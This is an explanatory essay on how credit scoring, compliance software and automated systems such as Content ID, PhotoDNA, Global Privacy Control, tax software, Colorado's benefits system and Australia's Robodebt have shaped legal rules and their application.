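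The rules may change again. In a March 2026 executive order, the president asked the CFPB to consider adjusting the ability-to-repay and qualified-mortgage requirements, according to Cooley's *CFPB Seeks Input on Potential Reforms to Mortgage Disclosure Rules, Rescission Rights*. The CFPB requested public comments in July, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Requests Information on Promoting Access to Mortgage Credit*. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Releases 2026 Regulatory Agenda Detailing Planned Rulemakings* (2026) lists August 2026 as the planned date for the first step towards a new rule.

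### Policymakers who asked why the scores worked

Mortgage regulators accepted that a borrower's credit history helps predict whether she will repay. But when car insurers began using scores based on credit records in the 1990s to predict claims and set prices, many state legislators and insurance commissioners objected. The sociologist Barbara Kiviat studied the resulting debates in *The Moral Limits of Predictive Practices* (2019).

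Insurers argued that the scores were fair because they predicted losses. In their view, a customer who was likely to cost more should pay more, regardless of why a poor credit record went with more claims. The Federal Trade Commission found in 2007 that the scores did predict claims on car insurance. But officials kept asking what an unpaid bill had to do with driving, and whether the customer was to blame for not paying it.

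Kiviat found that officials objected most when a score grouped people who seemed to deserve different treatment. One customer might have a poor record because she spent recklessly, and another because she had lost her job or fallen seriously ill. If their records looked the same, the formula treated them the same. Officials thought the second customer should not be penalized for her misfortune, even if she was just as likely to make a claim.

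This view affected legislation. Some states required or encouraged insurers to make exceptions for customers whose credit had suffered because of events such as serious illness, divorce or the death of a spouse. California, Hawaii and Massachusetts do not allow insurers to use credit information to set car insurance prices. Most states still permit the practice with restrictions, so insurers have largely kept it, but they did not win acceptance for the principle that any information that predicts claims is fair to use.

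Kiviat's evidence covers what officials argued in public, which may not be what persuaded them. Legislators may object to a score because voters complain about their premiums, for example. The compromises are stronger evidence of a moral judgment. Illness and bereavement do not necessarily make a score less accurate, so an exception for them makes little sense if only prediction matters.

### Which data people think are fair

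Kiviat then surveyed a nationally representative sample of Americans for *Which Data Fairly Differentiate?* (2021). Participants rated how fair it was for car insurers and lenders to use different kinds of information, including credit scores, web browsing history and how often someone had moved home. She told them that the information predicted insurance claims or loan defaults, which ruled out the objection that it was not predictive.

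Participants still distinguished sharply between kinds of data, and in their own words they gave two main kinds of reasons. One was whether the information had a logical connection with the outcome. By that standard, a record of missed payments has an obvious bearing on a loan but not on a car crash, and browsing history has no obvious bearing on either. The other was whether the information lumped together people who were morally different, a concern Kiviat had also found among policymakers.

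The answers conflict with Regulation B, which accepts a scoring system largely on evidence that it predicts repayment. Many participants did not consider a proven correlation enough. The law and public opinion can coexist because most of the data in a conventional credit score concerns borrowing. Lenders that add less familiar data to their models may meet more resistance, even if their predictions improve.

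A single survey cannot show whether scoring has changed people's ideas of fairness. Americans might accept credit scores in lending because they see the connection with repayment, or because lenders have used them for decades. Car insurers had also used credit data for more than 20 years by the time of the survey, but people still objected, which suggests that long use alone does not create acceptance. But many drivers may not have known that their credit affected their premiums, so they could not have got used to the practice. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to repeat the same questions over many years, or compare states that allow the practice with states that forbid it.

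### The SCHUFA ruling

European law focuses instead on whether a machine made the decision alone. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that significantly affect them. It allows exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by legislation with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent.

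After a lender refused her a loan, a German woman asked SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, what data it held about her and how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general outline of its method, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It also argued that it had made no decision, because it only supplied information and the lender chose what to do with it.

The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected this argument in December 2023. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender or other business "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan. If only the bank's final step counted as the decision, the applicant would have little protection, because the agency would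 not have to explain its formula and the bank could not explain it without having seen it.

The European court treated lenders' heavy use of the score as a reason to restrict how a credit agency may produce it, whereas the trial judge in the tugboat case treated widespread use of radios as a reason to require them. An agency has more difficulty describing its score as mere advice when lenders follow it closely. The ruling does not ban credit scores, and it left the German court to decide whether national law gave SCHUFA a valid exception. A lender might also avoid the rule by giving other evidence real weight, though having a bank employee approve whatever the score indicates would probably not be enough.

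In February 2025 the same court ruled in an Austrian case that people are entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles behind an automated credit assessment. A company cannot just hand over a complex formula. The requirement resembles Regulation B's rule that a lender cannot explain a refusal just by saying the applicant fell short of the qualifying score.

### American regulators narrow the test for discrimination

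Regulation B changed in 2026. Since 1977 it had referred to an "effects test", under which a lending practice could be unlawful if it disproportionately harmed a protected group, even if the lender did not intend to discriminate. A lender could defend the practice by showing that it met a legitimate business need that less harmful means could not reasonably meet.

Pew's figures show how this could apply to a credit score cutoff. Between 2013 and 2023, about 37.5 per cent of Black mortgage borrowers had scores from 600 to 699, compared with 19.5 per cent of all borrowers. If a lender raised its minimum from 600 to 700, it would turn away borrowers in this range, and Black applicants would lose access at roughly twice the overall rate. Under the effects test, Black applicants could argue that a lower minimum or a fuller assessment would protect the lender nearly as well. The lender could reply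 that scores predict default. Among borrowers whose loans Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac bought between 1999 and 2024, 6.5 per cent of those with scores of 619 or less defaulted, compared with 0.4 per cent of those with scores from 760 to 779.

In April 2026, the CFPB published a rule that removed the effects test, effective 21 July, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* links the change to an April 2025 executive order that directed agencies to stop using this kind of test. The CFPB received about 64,500 comments on its proposal, most of them opposed, and adopted it unchanged, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*. Commenters are not a representative sample of the public, but their response gives no sign that the rule followed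 a shift in popular opinion.

The changes do not affect the four conditions for a sound scoring system, so lenders must still validate a system if they want to use age in it. But under the revised regulation, an applicant can no longer challenge a neutral cutoff only because of its unequal effects. Mortgage applicants may still be able to bring such a challenge under the Fair Housing Act, a separate law that covers home loans but not credit cards or car loans. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the act allows claims based on unequal effects.

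## Compliance tools that became legal requirements

A compliance tool is software an organisation uses to meet a legal duty or show that it meets one. The American mortgage rules of 2014 named the software whose approval lenders could rely on, but lawmakers more often require what an existing tool does, such as recognising a copied song, and let each company choose the product. Large platforms filtered copied music and child abuse images for years before European or British law called for it.

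### Content ID and the Copyright Directive

In 2007 the media company Viacom sued YouTube for $1 billion over programmes that users had uploaded, and YouTube launched Content ID later that year. Rightsholders supply copies of their songs or films. The software turns each copy into a digital fingerprint, compares new uploads with the fingerprints and makes a claim when it finds a match. The rightsholder decides in advance whether a match blocks the video, diverts its advertising revenue or only tracks its audience.

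Content ID went further than American or European law required, which meets one of Gibson's conditions for feedback. Under both, a service that hosted users' files could generally avoid liability by removing infringing files once it knew about them.

In 2016 the European Commission proposed making such measures compulsory for services that hold large amounts of copyrighted material. Open Rights Group's *Submission to the IPO call for views*, which criticises the plan, quotes the draft's reference to "content recognition technologies". The proposal relied on tools that companies had already built. The Commission noted that YouTube, SoundCloud and Dailymotion already used filters, so it expected the largest services to face limited extra costs. It also estimated that a small service could license music recognition from about €900 a month.

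The phrase did not survive into the Copyright Directive, which the European Union (2019) adopted in April 2019. Under Article 17, a service is liable for copyrighted works that users upload without permission unless it shows that it did three things:

- It made best efforts to get permission.
- It made best efforts, by "high industry standards of professional diligence", to keep out works that rightsholders had identified.
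- It promptly removed works when rightsholders notified it, and made best efforts to stop people uploading them again.

Under the directive's preamble, the test of those efforts is whether the service took the steps a "diligent operator" would take, considering best industry practices and the state of the art. This standard is much like the reasonable person standard in negligence law, except that it compares the service with other platforms. If leading platforms improve their filters, the duty can become stricter without any new legislation.

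A service's duties also depend on its size and the cost of filtering, and they are lighter for new services. For example, a two-year-old service with an annual turnover of €4 million and 1 million monthly visitors must seek licences and remove works when notified. If its audience grows to 6 million, it must also try to stop those works from reappearing. The full duty applies once it has been available in the EU for three years.

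### Limits on automatic blocking

Poland asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) to annul Article 17, arguing that it forced platforms to filter speech before publication. The court rejected the challenge in *Poland v European Parliament and Council* (2022) but accepted much of its premise. It found that services have to use automatic recognition tools, depending on the number and type of files they receive. At the hearing, neither the EU institutions nor the governments supporting them could suggest an alternative to these tools.

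The CJEU upheld the article because of its safeguards for users. A service need only make its best efforts to block infringing works, but it must ensure that lawful uploads stay available. The court repeated its earlier view that a filter that might not adequately distinguish lawful from unlawful content is incompatible with freedom of expression. The digital rights group EFF reads the judgment as confirming a de facto filtering requirement, but with strong protection for users.

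That protection is difficult to put into software. A fingerprint can show that a video contains 12 seconds of a song, but not whether the video is a parody. German legislators needed numerical limits because software was going to apply the rule, and they chose the figures themselves. Their 2021 law implementing Article 17 presumes that certain minor uses are lawful, including up to 15 seconds of a film or soundtrack and up to 160 characters of text. To qualify, an upload must use less than half of the work, combine it with other material and earn little or no money. A service may not automatically block such an upload, although a rightsholder can still complain about it.

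The latest statistics show how rarely anyone questions an automated claim. TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025* gives these worldwide figures:

| Content ID in 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| Claims | 2,502,941,368 |
| Claims that uploaders disputed | 12,840,608 (0.51%) |
| Disputes that uploaders won | about 8.7 million (67.42%) |
| Claims that reached the last stage before court | 10,698 |

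Neither percentage measures how often claims were wrong. In more than 90 per cent of claims, rightsholders chose to earn money from the video instead of removing it, so many uploaders had little reason to object even to a wrong claim. But YouTube also counts a dispute as successful if the claimant does not answer within 30 days, so some of the 8.7 million may have been sound claims that nobody defended.

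One mistaken reference file can also produce many wrong claims. YouTube describes a news channel that submitted public-domain footage of a Mars rover as a reference file. Content ID then made claims against other users of the footage, including NASA, which had produced it. If a user disputes a Content ID claim, the claimant gets the first chance to decide whether it was right. European law adopted automated matching but did not leave rightsholders to settle the resulting disputes. Article 17 entitles uploaders in the EU to human review of blocking decisions, an impartial out-of-court procedure and access to a court.

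### Matching known images of abuse

Microsoft and the computer scientist Hany Farid developed PhotoDNA in 2009 to find copies of known child abuse images. It converts a picture to greyscale, resizes it, divides it into a grid and records how the brightness changes in each part. The result is a fingerprint, or hash, of 144 numbers. Small edits to a picture change the numbers only slightly, so the software looks for fingerprints close enough to that of a known image.

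If an image's fingerprint had only four numbers, a known illegal image might have the fingerprint 12, 40, 7, 33. A brightened copy gives 13, 38, 7, 34, a total difference of 4. A badly cropped copy gives 20, 31, 12, 29, a total difference of 26. A platform that accepts differences of up to 10 catches only the brightened copy. Accepting up to 30 would catch both, but would also flag more innocent pictures. Whoever chooses the cut-off therefore decides how many innocent users to put under suspicion to find one more illegal image.

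Facebook, Google and other large companies adopted this kind of matching voluntarily. Britain turned it into a legal expectation through the Online Safety Act 2023, which requires online services to deal with illegal content and tells the regulator, Ofcom, to publish codes of practice. The first codes for illegal content took effect in March 2025. They recommend hash matching for child abuse images to three groups of services:

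- large services with a medium or high risk of hosting such images
- other services with a high risk and more than 700,000 monthly users in the UK
- file-storage and file-sharing services with a high risk, whatever their size.

The recommendation covers content that users share publicly, not private messages. It lets each service set its own matching cut-off, which should balance catching illegal images against flagging innocent ones. The Act requires Ofcom to consider how accurate, effective and unbiased a technology is before recommending it in a code. This is easier to do for a tool with a long record of voluntary use than for a new one.

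The codes are a safe harbour. According to the UK government, a service that follows all the relevant measures counts as having met the corresponding duties, though the measures themselves are not mandatory. A service that uses another method has to show that it works equally well. Most companies would presumably find it cheaper to install the recommended tool than to prove that another method is as good.

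In May 2026 Ofcom's *Statement* (2026) extended the approach to intimate images shared without the subject's consent. Ofcom's *Draft amendments to illegal content codes of practice for user-to-user services* (2026) add a hash-matching measure for certain services on which users can share images or videos. Ofcom recommends using a database of fingerprints, or hashes, "such as the market leader, StopNCII". The British charity SWGfL launched StopNCII in 2021 with support from Meta. People who fear that an image will circulate can create its fingerprint on their own device, and participating platforms check uploads against it without receiving the image.

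A written statement to Parliament in June, published by Parallel Parliament (2026), describes the measure as "a clear legal expectation" that services will use this technology or "demonstrably equivalent tools". This wording is firmer than a recommendation's legal status suggests, but it probably describes the practical effect well. The amendment needed to pass through Parliament, and Ofcom expected it to take effect in autumn 2026. *UK intimate image abuse rules sharpen expectations for platforms, search engines* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the measure also covers AI-generated fakes. However, matching cannot detect a new fake until someone adds its fingerprint to the database.

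Ofcom has a separate power to order a service to use accredited technology against terrorism or child abuse content. The technology must first meet minimum standards of accuracy, and Ofcom planned to advise the government on those standards in spring 2026. This resembles Berz's proposal for medical AI, in which an institution examines a tool before the law requires its use.

American companies use the same image-matching tools, but federal law requires them only to report child abuse material they know about and states that they need not search for it. One reason is constitutional, since a court might treat a company compelled to search as an agent of the state and exclude the evidence because there was no warrant. The difference between the two countries shows that wide use of an effective tool does not by itself make it a legal requirement.

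### Browser signals that refuse tracking

Do Not Track was a browser setting that sent a signal asking each website a user visited not to track them. Researchers proposed it in 2009, and the main browsers soon offered it. But no American law required websites to comply. A 2013 California law only made them disclose how they responded, so a site could lawfully ignore the signal if it said so. In 2012 Microsoft turned the setting on by default in a new version of Internet Explorer, and advertisers objected that the signal no longer expressed a user's choice. Most websites ignored the signal, and the group working on a common standard closed in 2019.

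In 2020 California gave residents the right to stop businesses from selling their personal information. Regulations that took effect that August required businesses to treat a "user-enabled" privacy control, such as a browser setting, as a valid request to opt out. In explaining the rule, the state attorney general's office pointed to Do Not Track and predicted that businesses would ignore any new signal if they could.

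A coalition of browser makers, publishers and researchers launched Global Privacy Control two months later, in October 2020. It too sends a short message with each request for a page. Lawmakers wrote the regulations before this signal existed. They had an earlier, failed tool in mind, and developers then built a new one to fit the law.

California's attorney general endorsed Global Privacy Control, an opt-out signal sent by browsers, and in 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle allegations that included ignoring it. In October 2025 California passed a law requiring browsers to offer a setting that sends an opt-out signal, starting in January 2027. Firefox, Brave and DuckDuckGo already had one, but Chrome, Safari and Edge did not. The law therefore requires all browsers to offer what some already did, although users still have to turn the signal on.

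### Instructions to web crawlers

A robots.txt file lists the parts of a website that crawlers, the programs that automatically collect web pages, should not visit. The software engineer Martijn Koster proposed the format in 1994, mainly to stop crawlers from overloading websites. Search engines generally followed it, though the file cannot block a crawler that ignores it.

Article 4 of the European Union's Copyright Directive gave robots.txt instructions possible legal significance. It allows anyone to copy lawfully accessible works for automated analysis unless the rightsholder has expressly reserved the right, for example by "machine-readable means". The EU's AI Act of 2024 then required developers of general-purpose AI models to have a policy for identifying and respecting these reservations. In July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice whose signatories commit to using crawlers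 that follow robots.txt and other suitable machine-readable signals.

The code is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it, but signatories can use it to show that they comply with the Act. A convention about network traffic has thus become evidence of respect for copyright, though it only partly suits that purpose. Whoever runs a website controls its file, so a novelist cannot use it to protect a copy of her book that someone else has posted on a site she doesn't run.

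### Accessibility software that regulators rejected

Vendors sold automated accessibility add-ons, often called overlays, as a similar shortcut to complying with disability law. A website owner pastes in a line of code, and the software is meant to repair the pages for people who use screen readers or cannot use a mouse. The company accessiBe advertised that its product could make any website comply with the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, an international technical standard.

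In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that accessiBe's compliance claim was false or unsupported. According to the complaint, the company's overlay failed to make basic elements such as menus, headings and images accessible on many sites. The FTC also alleged that accessiBe presented paid reviews as independent opinions. The company agreed to pay $1 million, and a final order issued that April bars it from making such compliance claims without adequate evidence. The case settled, so no court tested the allegations. The order does not forbid the use of overlays.

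American disability law has still borrowed from technical practice. In 2024 the Department of Justice adopted a version of the same guidelines as the standard for state and local government websites. A government body's pages must meet the standard whichever software it uses. Installing an overlay does not give it a presumption of compliance like the one British platforms get by following Ofcom's codes.

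### Why some tools became law

Do Not Track and Global Privacy Control work in almost the same way, so technical quality does not explain the different results for the two browser signals. Global Privacy Control succeeded where Do Not Track had failed because Californians had by then acquired a right that they could exercise through the signal. Image matching likewise helped services meet a duty to tackle content that was already illegal, and robots.txt gave rightsholders a practical way to use the option in Article 4.

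Tools also seem more likely to become legal requirements if they perform a narrow task that outsiders can check. A regulator can visit a website with an opt-out signal switched on and see whether the site still sends data to advertisers, or ask a platform which fingerprint database it uses. Accessibility is harder to check because somebody has to try to use the website, and a product that repairs some faults may leave others that make the site useless to a blind customer. Copyright filters fit this explanation less well because they cannot judge parody or quotation. European lawmakers adopted them anyway and relied on complaints and courts to correct the mistakes.

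Political support may matter as much as reliability. Record companies and film studios wanted filters, and child-protection groups wanted image matching. The advertising industry had strong reasons to resist Do Not Track. Customers wanted overlays as cheap protection from lawsuits, but the people overlays were supposed to help were often hostile to them, and the National Federation of the Blind publicly condemned accessiBe in 2021. There are too few cases to tell which of these explanations matters most.

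In all the successful cases, legislators or regulators openly wrote an existing practice into their rules. This is more deliberate than the process described in the theory of legal endogeneity, where courts gradually come to accept a practice. The influence is also easier to document, because the drafts, dates and official explanations are public.

### Whether the owners of a tool gain

When the law requires a tool, a company that has already built one can comply at little extra cost. By 2016 YouTube had spent more than $60 million on Content ID, or about 5 cents per user for its roughly 1.3 billion users. Spending the same amount would cost a rival with 10 million users $6 per user. YouTube has since said it has invested "hundreds of millions of dollars" in copyright tools, so matching its system would now cost much more.

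A smaller rival can license a filter instead of building one, which benefits vendors such as Audible Magic. The directive's allowances for size and cost reduce the burden further. YouTube campaigned against Article 17 before its adoption, even though it owned the best-known filter. The article made platforms directly liable for users' uploads and strengthened rightsholders in licensing negotiations, and YouTube evidently thought these drawbacks outweighed any advantage over competitors.

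Other tools offered their creators little direct profit. Microsoft lets qualifying organisations use PhotoDNA for free, a charity runs StopNCII, and anyone can adopt Global Privacy Control or robots.txt. Their owners may gain influence instead. If most British platforms rely on StopNCII, the charity's decisions about which fingerprints to accept will affect what people can post on all of them. No study appears to have measured whether any of these laws increased the market share of a company that already had the required tool.

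### Tools that never became law

These cases cannot show how often a compliance tool becomes a legal requirement, because successful cases are much easier to find. A statute or code leaves a public record, but a tool that companies quietly abandon may leave only old product manuals. Do Not Track and accessiBe are exceptions because Do Not Track failed after a long public dispute and accessiBe attracted a federal regulator's attention.

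A less familiar example is P3P, a format completed in 2002 that let websites describe their privacy practices in a form browsers could read automatically. That same year, Congress required federal agencies to publish machine-readable privacy policies, but no similar requirement applied to private businesses. Many websites used P3P incorrectly or not at all, and browsers eventually dropped it. A search limited to current legal requirements would not find P3P.

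Suppose 50 compliance tools were in wide use in 2010 and five later became legal requirements. Someone who studied those five and two well-known failures would find a success rate of 71 per cent, when the true rate was 10 per cent. Researchers could avoid this error by listing the tools in use at a given date, perhaps from trade directories or companies' purchasing records, and tracking what happened to each one. They could also check whether the tools that became mandatory were more reliable or had more powerful supporters than the rest.

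## How compliance software changes what regulations mean

A legal duty can change while its wording stays the same, because organisations have to turn the wording into procedures or code before their staff can apply it. If courts and officials accept the result as compliance, it becomes the law in practice. The best statistical evidence of this is about workplace procedures under American employment law, not software. The evidence on software comes mainly from tax and welfare, where programs calculate what people owe or may receive.

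### How company procedures became evidence of fairness

American civil rights statutes ban discrimination at work but do not tell employers which policies or offices to set up to prevent it. The sociologist Lauren Edelman developed the theory of legal endogeneity from cases like this. In her account, employers who face a vague duty create visible evidence of compliance, such as anti-discrimination policies, grievance procedures and formal performance reviews. Other employers copy these measures, and lawyers advise clients that the measures offer protection in court. Judges grow used to seeing them and begin to treat them as a sign that an employer is fair, even if they do little to prevent discrimination.

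*When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) tested the theory on 1,024 federal opinions from 1965 to 1999. *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) used the same opinions to examine who won. The researchers found about 51,000 decisions under five civil rights statutes in a legal database, put them in date order and took every fiftieth. Law students with at least 100 hours of training recorded how the judge treated any of 45 kinds of policy, office or practice.

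The students coded an opinion as deferential if the judge used a procedure as evidence against discrimination without examining whether it worked, or despite strong signs that it did not. In *Grubb v. W. A. Foote Memorial Hospital* (1984), an appeal court held a dismissed worker's failure to use the hospital's grievance procedure against him, although the personnel director had told him it would be useless. In *Leopold v. Baccarat* (2000), under the company's harassment policy, the employee was supposed to complain first to her supervisor, the man she accused. The judge acknowledged this but ruled for the company, writing that "any reasonable policy will do". The students did not code an opinion as deferential if the judge examined the procedure even briefly, so the figures are conservative.

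Deference appeared in 20 to 30 per cent of trial court opinions in the 1970s and 1980s, and in more than 35 per cent by 1999. In appeal court opinions, the share rose from zero before 1980 to almost 30 per cent by the mid-1990s. Part of this increase may reflect the spread of the procedures. If judges accepted half of the procedures they saw, and the share of cases involving one rose from 40 to 70 per cent, deference would rise from 20 to 35 per cent even if no judge became less critical.

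Employees won at least part of their case in 43 per cent of the opinions. After allowing for other differences between cases, Krieger and colleagues found that each procedure a judge deferred to reduced the odds of such a win by about two-thirds. If an employee had a 43 per cent chance of winning, deference to one procedure would lower it to about 20 per cent. The effect was almost as large when judges merely noted a procedure as when they examined it and found it adequate.

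A judge who has already decided for the employer may mention its procedures only to support that conclusion, so the link between deference and rulings for employers does not prove that deference decides cases. But the link held when the researchers compared opinions by the same judge, and it was strongest among liberal judges, who otherwise sided with employees more often. The researchers add that, whether or not deference caused the rulings, employers learn from these precedents that even an ineffective procedure can protect them.

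In 1998 the Supreme Court gave complaint procedures a formal role in some harassment cases. Under *Faragher v. City of Boca Raton* and *Burlington Industries v. Ellerth*, an employer can defend itself by showing that it took reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment and that the employee unreasonably failed to use its procedures. Many employers had adopted such procedures long before these decisions, which fits the theory. Yet Edelman and colleagues found that judges deferred most where the employee lacked clout and where the judges had to rule on things they could not observe, such as an employer's motives.

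### When the procedure is a program

Kenneth Bamberger's *Technologies of Compliance* (2010) made a similar argument about the software banks use to manage risk and comply with financial regulation. According to Caroline Bradley's review for Jotwell, he argued that programmers interpret the law when they translate it into code. Regulators may deliberately choose a broad principle, and the software then applies it as a fixed rule that the bank's managers may not fully understand.

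Suppose the law tells banks to report suspicious transactions, and a bank's software flags anyone who deposits more than $9,000 in cash in a week. The bank's staff investigate only the flags, so they never look at a customer who deposits $8,900, even though the law still requires the bank to report that customer if the deposits are suspicious. If inspectors then judge the bank by how quickly it deals with its flags, they have accepted the programmer's definition of suspicion.

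Software is harder to challenge than the procedures Edelman studied. The employee in *Leopold* could read her employer's policy and show the judge what was wrong with it, but a bank's customer cannot read the bank's code. Bamberger objected to leaving legal interpretation to private companies whose work regulators cannot see. He wanted more openness, better technical expertise among regulators and a larger role for human judgment. His argument is plausible, but nobody appears to have tested it by counting court opinions, as Edelman did.

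### Tax rules that few people could calculate by hand

Software can also affect the text of a law by letting legislators write rules that would once have been impractical. Zelenak's *Complex Tax Legislation in the TurboTax Era* (2010) argues that this happened to the American income tax. When people completed their returns by hand, Congress could not demand pages of arithmetic from millions of voters without provoking complaints. The share of returns prepared by computer rose from 13 per cent for 1987 to 67 per cent for 1997 and 89 per cent for 2006, by which time most taxpayers no longer did the arithmetic themselves.

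One of his two main examples is the alternative minimum tax, which Congress introduced in an early form in 1969 to stop wealthy people from avoiding tax through deductions. A taxpayer calculates her tax under the ordinary rules and again under a second set that disallows many deductions, then pays the higher amount. Suppose she owes $33,000 under the ordinary rules and $32,000 under the second set. If Congress cuts her ordinary tax by $4,000 but leaves the minimum tax unchanged, her bill falls by only $1,000, to $32,000.

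This is roughly what happened after Congress cut the ordinary income tax in 2001 and 2003. The number of people paying the minimum tax rose from 1.3 million in 2001 to 4 million in 2005. Many were not especially rich, and the deduction they most often lost was for state and local taxes. Zelenak suspects that Congress would have heard far more complaints if these taxpayers had needed to work out their tax both ways by hand. The Tax Policy Center made the same argument in a blog post about 2011 returns, noting that the minimum tax form had 12 pages of instructions.

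His other example is the phase-out, which gradually withdraws a tax benefit as income rises. A couple in the 25 per cent tax bracket might expect to keep $750 of an extra $1,000 in earnings. If the extra income also reduces their child tax credit by $50, they keep only $700. Congress introduced several phase-outs in 1997 alone, and at least one affected more than 70 million of the 138 million individual returns for 2006. Zelenak objects that people cannot plan around such rules, or judge whether they are fair, when they see only the software's final figure.

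He concedes that proving software caused the complexity would probably be impossible. The timing only partly supports him, since the first phase-outs date from 1954 and 1975, and Congress added more in 1986, when few returns were prepared on computers. Congress also made little new use of two similar devices, one that allows a deduction only above a certain share of income and one that increases a benefit as income rises. Both are about as hard to calculate as phase-outs, but they were less useful for limiting the cost of new benefits or raising taxes inconspicuously. Software may have made complicated rules easier to pass, but Congress still needed a reason to want them.

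A complicated tax code has other explanations. Donaldson (2003), in *The Easy Case Against Tax Simplification*, lists efforts to influence people's behaviour, frequent changes in the law and the complexity of the economy itself. Marron (2012), in *Should We Blame TurboTax for Tax Code Complexity?*, accepts that people tolerate more complexity when software makes it easier to handle, and compares this to hikers who take more risks because they carry a phone. He also relays an accusation about lobbying by Intuit, which makes TurboTax. A vendor that lobbied successfully would influence the law directly, which differs from the process Zelenak describes.

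Later tax laws give mixed support to his argument. A 2017 law raised the amount of income exempt from the minimum tax and limited the deduction for state and local taxes, and the number of people paying the minimum tax fell to about 200,000 the following year. Nearly everyone used software by then, so its spread did not make the complexity permanent. But in 2025 Congress created new deductions for tips, overtime pay, car loan interest and people aged 65 or over, all with phase-outs.

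Technology can also make a rule fairer. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) once let taxpayers calculate interest on some loans with the Rule of 78s, an easy but inaccurate shortcut. Hewlett-Packard introduced a popular financial calculator in 1982, and the IRS withdrew the shortcut for most purposes the next year. Its ruling did not mention calculators, but Zelenak doubts that the timing was a coincidence.

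### Taxpayers who blame the software

The US Tax Court has not let software define what the law requires of taxpayers. A person who underpays because of negligence can face a penalty of 20 per cent of the unpaid tax, unless she had reasonable cause and acted in good faith. In *Bunney v. Commissioner* (2000), the court rejected a taxpayer's attempt to blame his software, reasoning that such programs are only as good as the information people enter. In *Lam v. Commissioner* (2010), a couple compared themselves to Treasury Secretary Timothy Geithner, who had used TurboTax and made mistakes on his own returns, but they still had to pay the penalty.

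A careful user can sometimes escape the penalty. In *Olsen v. Commissioner* (2011), the taxpayer bought a more advanced version of his usual program to handle an unfamiliar form, then made a single data-entry mistake. The court accepted that he had acted reasonably and in good faith. He still owed the tax, because an error made with software does not change the tax code. Mortgage lenders had stronger protection when the law let them rely on an approval from Fannie Mae's software.

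### Eligibility rules in Colorado

Mistakes in welfare software can do more harm, because officials use it to decide whether someone receives food or medical care. In 2004 Colorado began using the Colorado Benefits Management System to decide who qualified for several programmes. Over the next three years, programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into it. One denied Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, to patients with breast or cervical cancer by applying income and asset limits that were in neither state nor federal law. Another denied food benefits to people with past drug convictions, although Colorado law allowed them to receive those benefits.

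In *Technological Due Process* (2008), Citron used such cases to argue that programmers routinely change policy when they translate it into code. A state agency would normally have to publish a proposed asset limit and invite comments, but in Colorado a new limit took effect without anyone proposing it. *The Automated Administrative State* (2020) attributes most of the wrong rules in American benefits software to mistakes or inattention, so few of these changes were deliberate attempts to bypass the legislature.

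A claimant can appeal, but Citron warned that hearing officers tend to assume that the computer is right. American courts also weigh the cost of extra procedures against their value in preventing mistakes, which makes it hard for one person to obtain a full examination of the code. Suppose an examination costs $200,000 and the claimant has lost $3,000 in benefits. For her case alone, it looks like a waste of money. But if the same faulty rule has taken $3,000 from each of 1,000 people, the total loss is $3 million and the examination is worthwhile.

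Colorado's system continued to cause problems. The state repaid the federal government $9.4 million in 2008 because of errors in processing food benefits, and a moderately complicated application could take a county worker through 80 screens (Georgetown Center on Poverty and Inequality, 2026). The Colorado Center on Law and Policy (2020) traced later errors to the same system, which had used old financial information and given people the wrong response deadline. Someone who loses benefits because of a wrong deadline has in effect been held to a different rule from the one in the regulations.

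The errors did not change the law, and advocates could still compare the code with the regulations and demand corrections. Similarly, Howe writes in *New Technologies, Old Rights* that the technology American benefits offices adopted during the pandemic mostly changed how people apply and communicate with the agency, and left the eligibility rules alone. These procedural changes have become standard even though most offices have reopened.

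### Robodebt and the averaged fortnight

In 2016 Australia's welfare agency began using an automated system, later known as Robodebt, to find people it had supposedly overpaid. It compared the income people had reported to the agency with annual figures from the tax office. If someone did not explain a difference, or could not find payslips that were sometimes years old, the system divided the annual income by 26 and assumed the person had earned that amount every fortnight. Australian law based most of these payments on what a person actually earned in each fortnight.

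Suppose a benefit pays $500 a fortnight. Recipients can earn $150 a fortnight without losing any of it, and lose 50 cents for every dollar above that. A woman earns $1,500 a fortnight for the first half of the year and claims nothing. She then loses her job, earns nothing for the remaining 13 fortnights and claims the full benefit. Her earnings for the year are $19,500, an average of $750 a fortnight.

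| While she was on benefits | Actual income | Averaged income |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings per fortnight | $0 | $750 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | $500 | $200 |
| Benefit due over 13 fortnights | $6,500 | $2,600 |
| Benefit paid | $6,500 | $6,500 |
| Apparent debt | $0 | $3,900 |

She reported everything correctly and received what she was entitled to, but the averaged figures create a debt of $3,900. Averaging is accurate for people with steady earnings, but many people on benefits move in and out of work. Officials had used averaging before 2016, usually after making their own inquiries. The automated system applied it on a much larger scale and left recipients to prove that they owed nothing.

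Government lawyers warned in 2014 that the plan did not fit the legislation, according to a royal commission's 2023 report. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that reviewed welfare decisions, ruled in several cases that averaging alone could not establish a debt. The agency did not appeal, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so most people who received debt notices never heard about his rulings.

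In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt it had claimed from Deanna Amato had no legal basis, and it stopped relying on averaging alone. When the court approved a class action settlement in 2021, it found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation.

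For more than three years, averaged fortnightly income was in effect the law for anyone who could not disprove it. The legislation did not change, and the software's rule lost when the question finally reached the Federal Court. The scheme relied on simple division, so the outcome did not depend on the software being hard to understand. Few people could afford to contest a debt in court, and the agency could accept an occasional defeat at the tribunal without changing its method.

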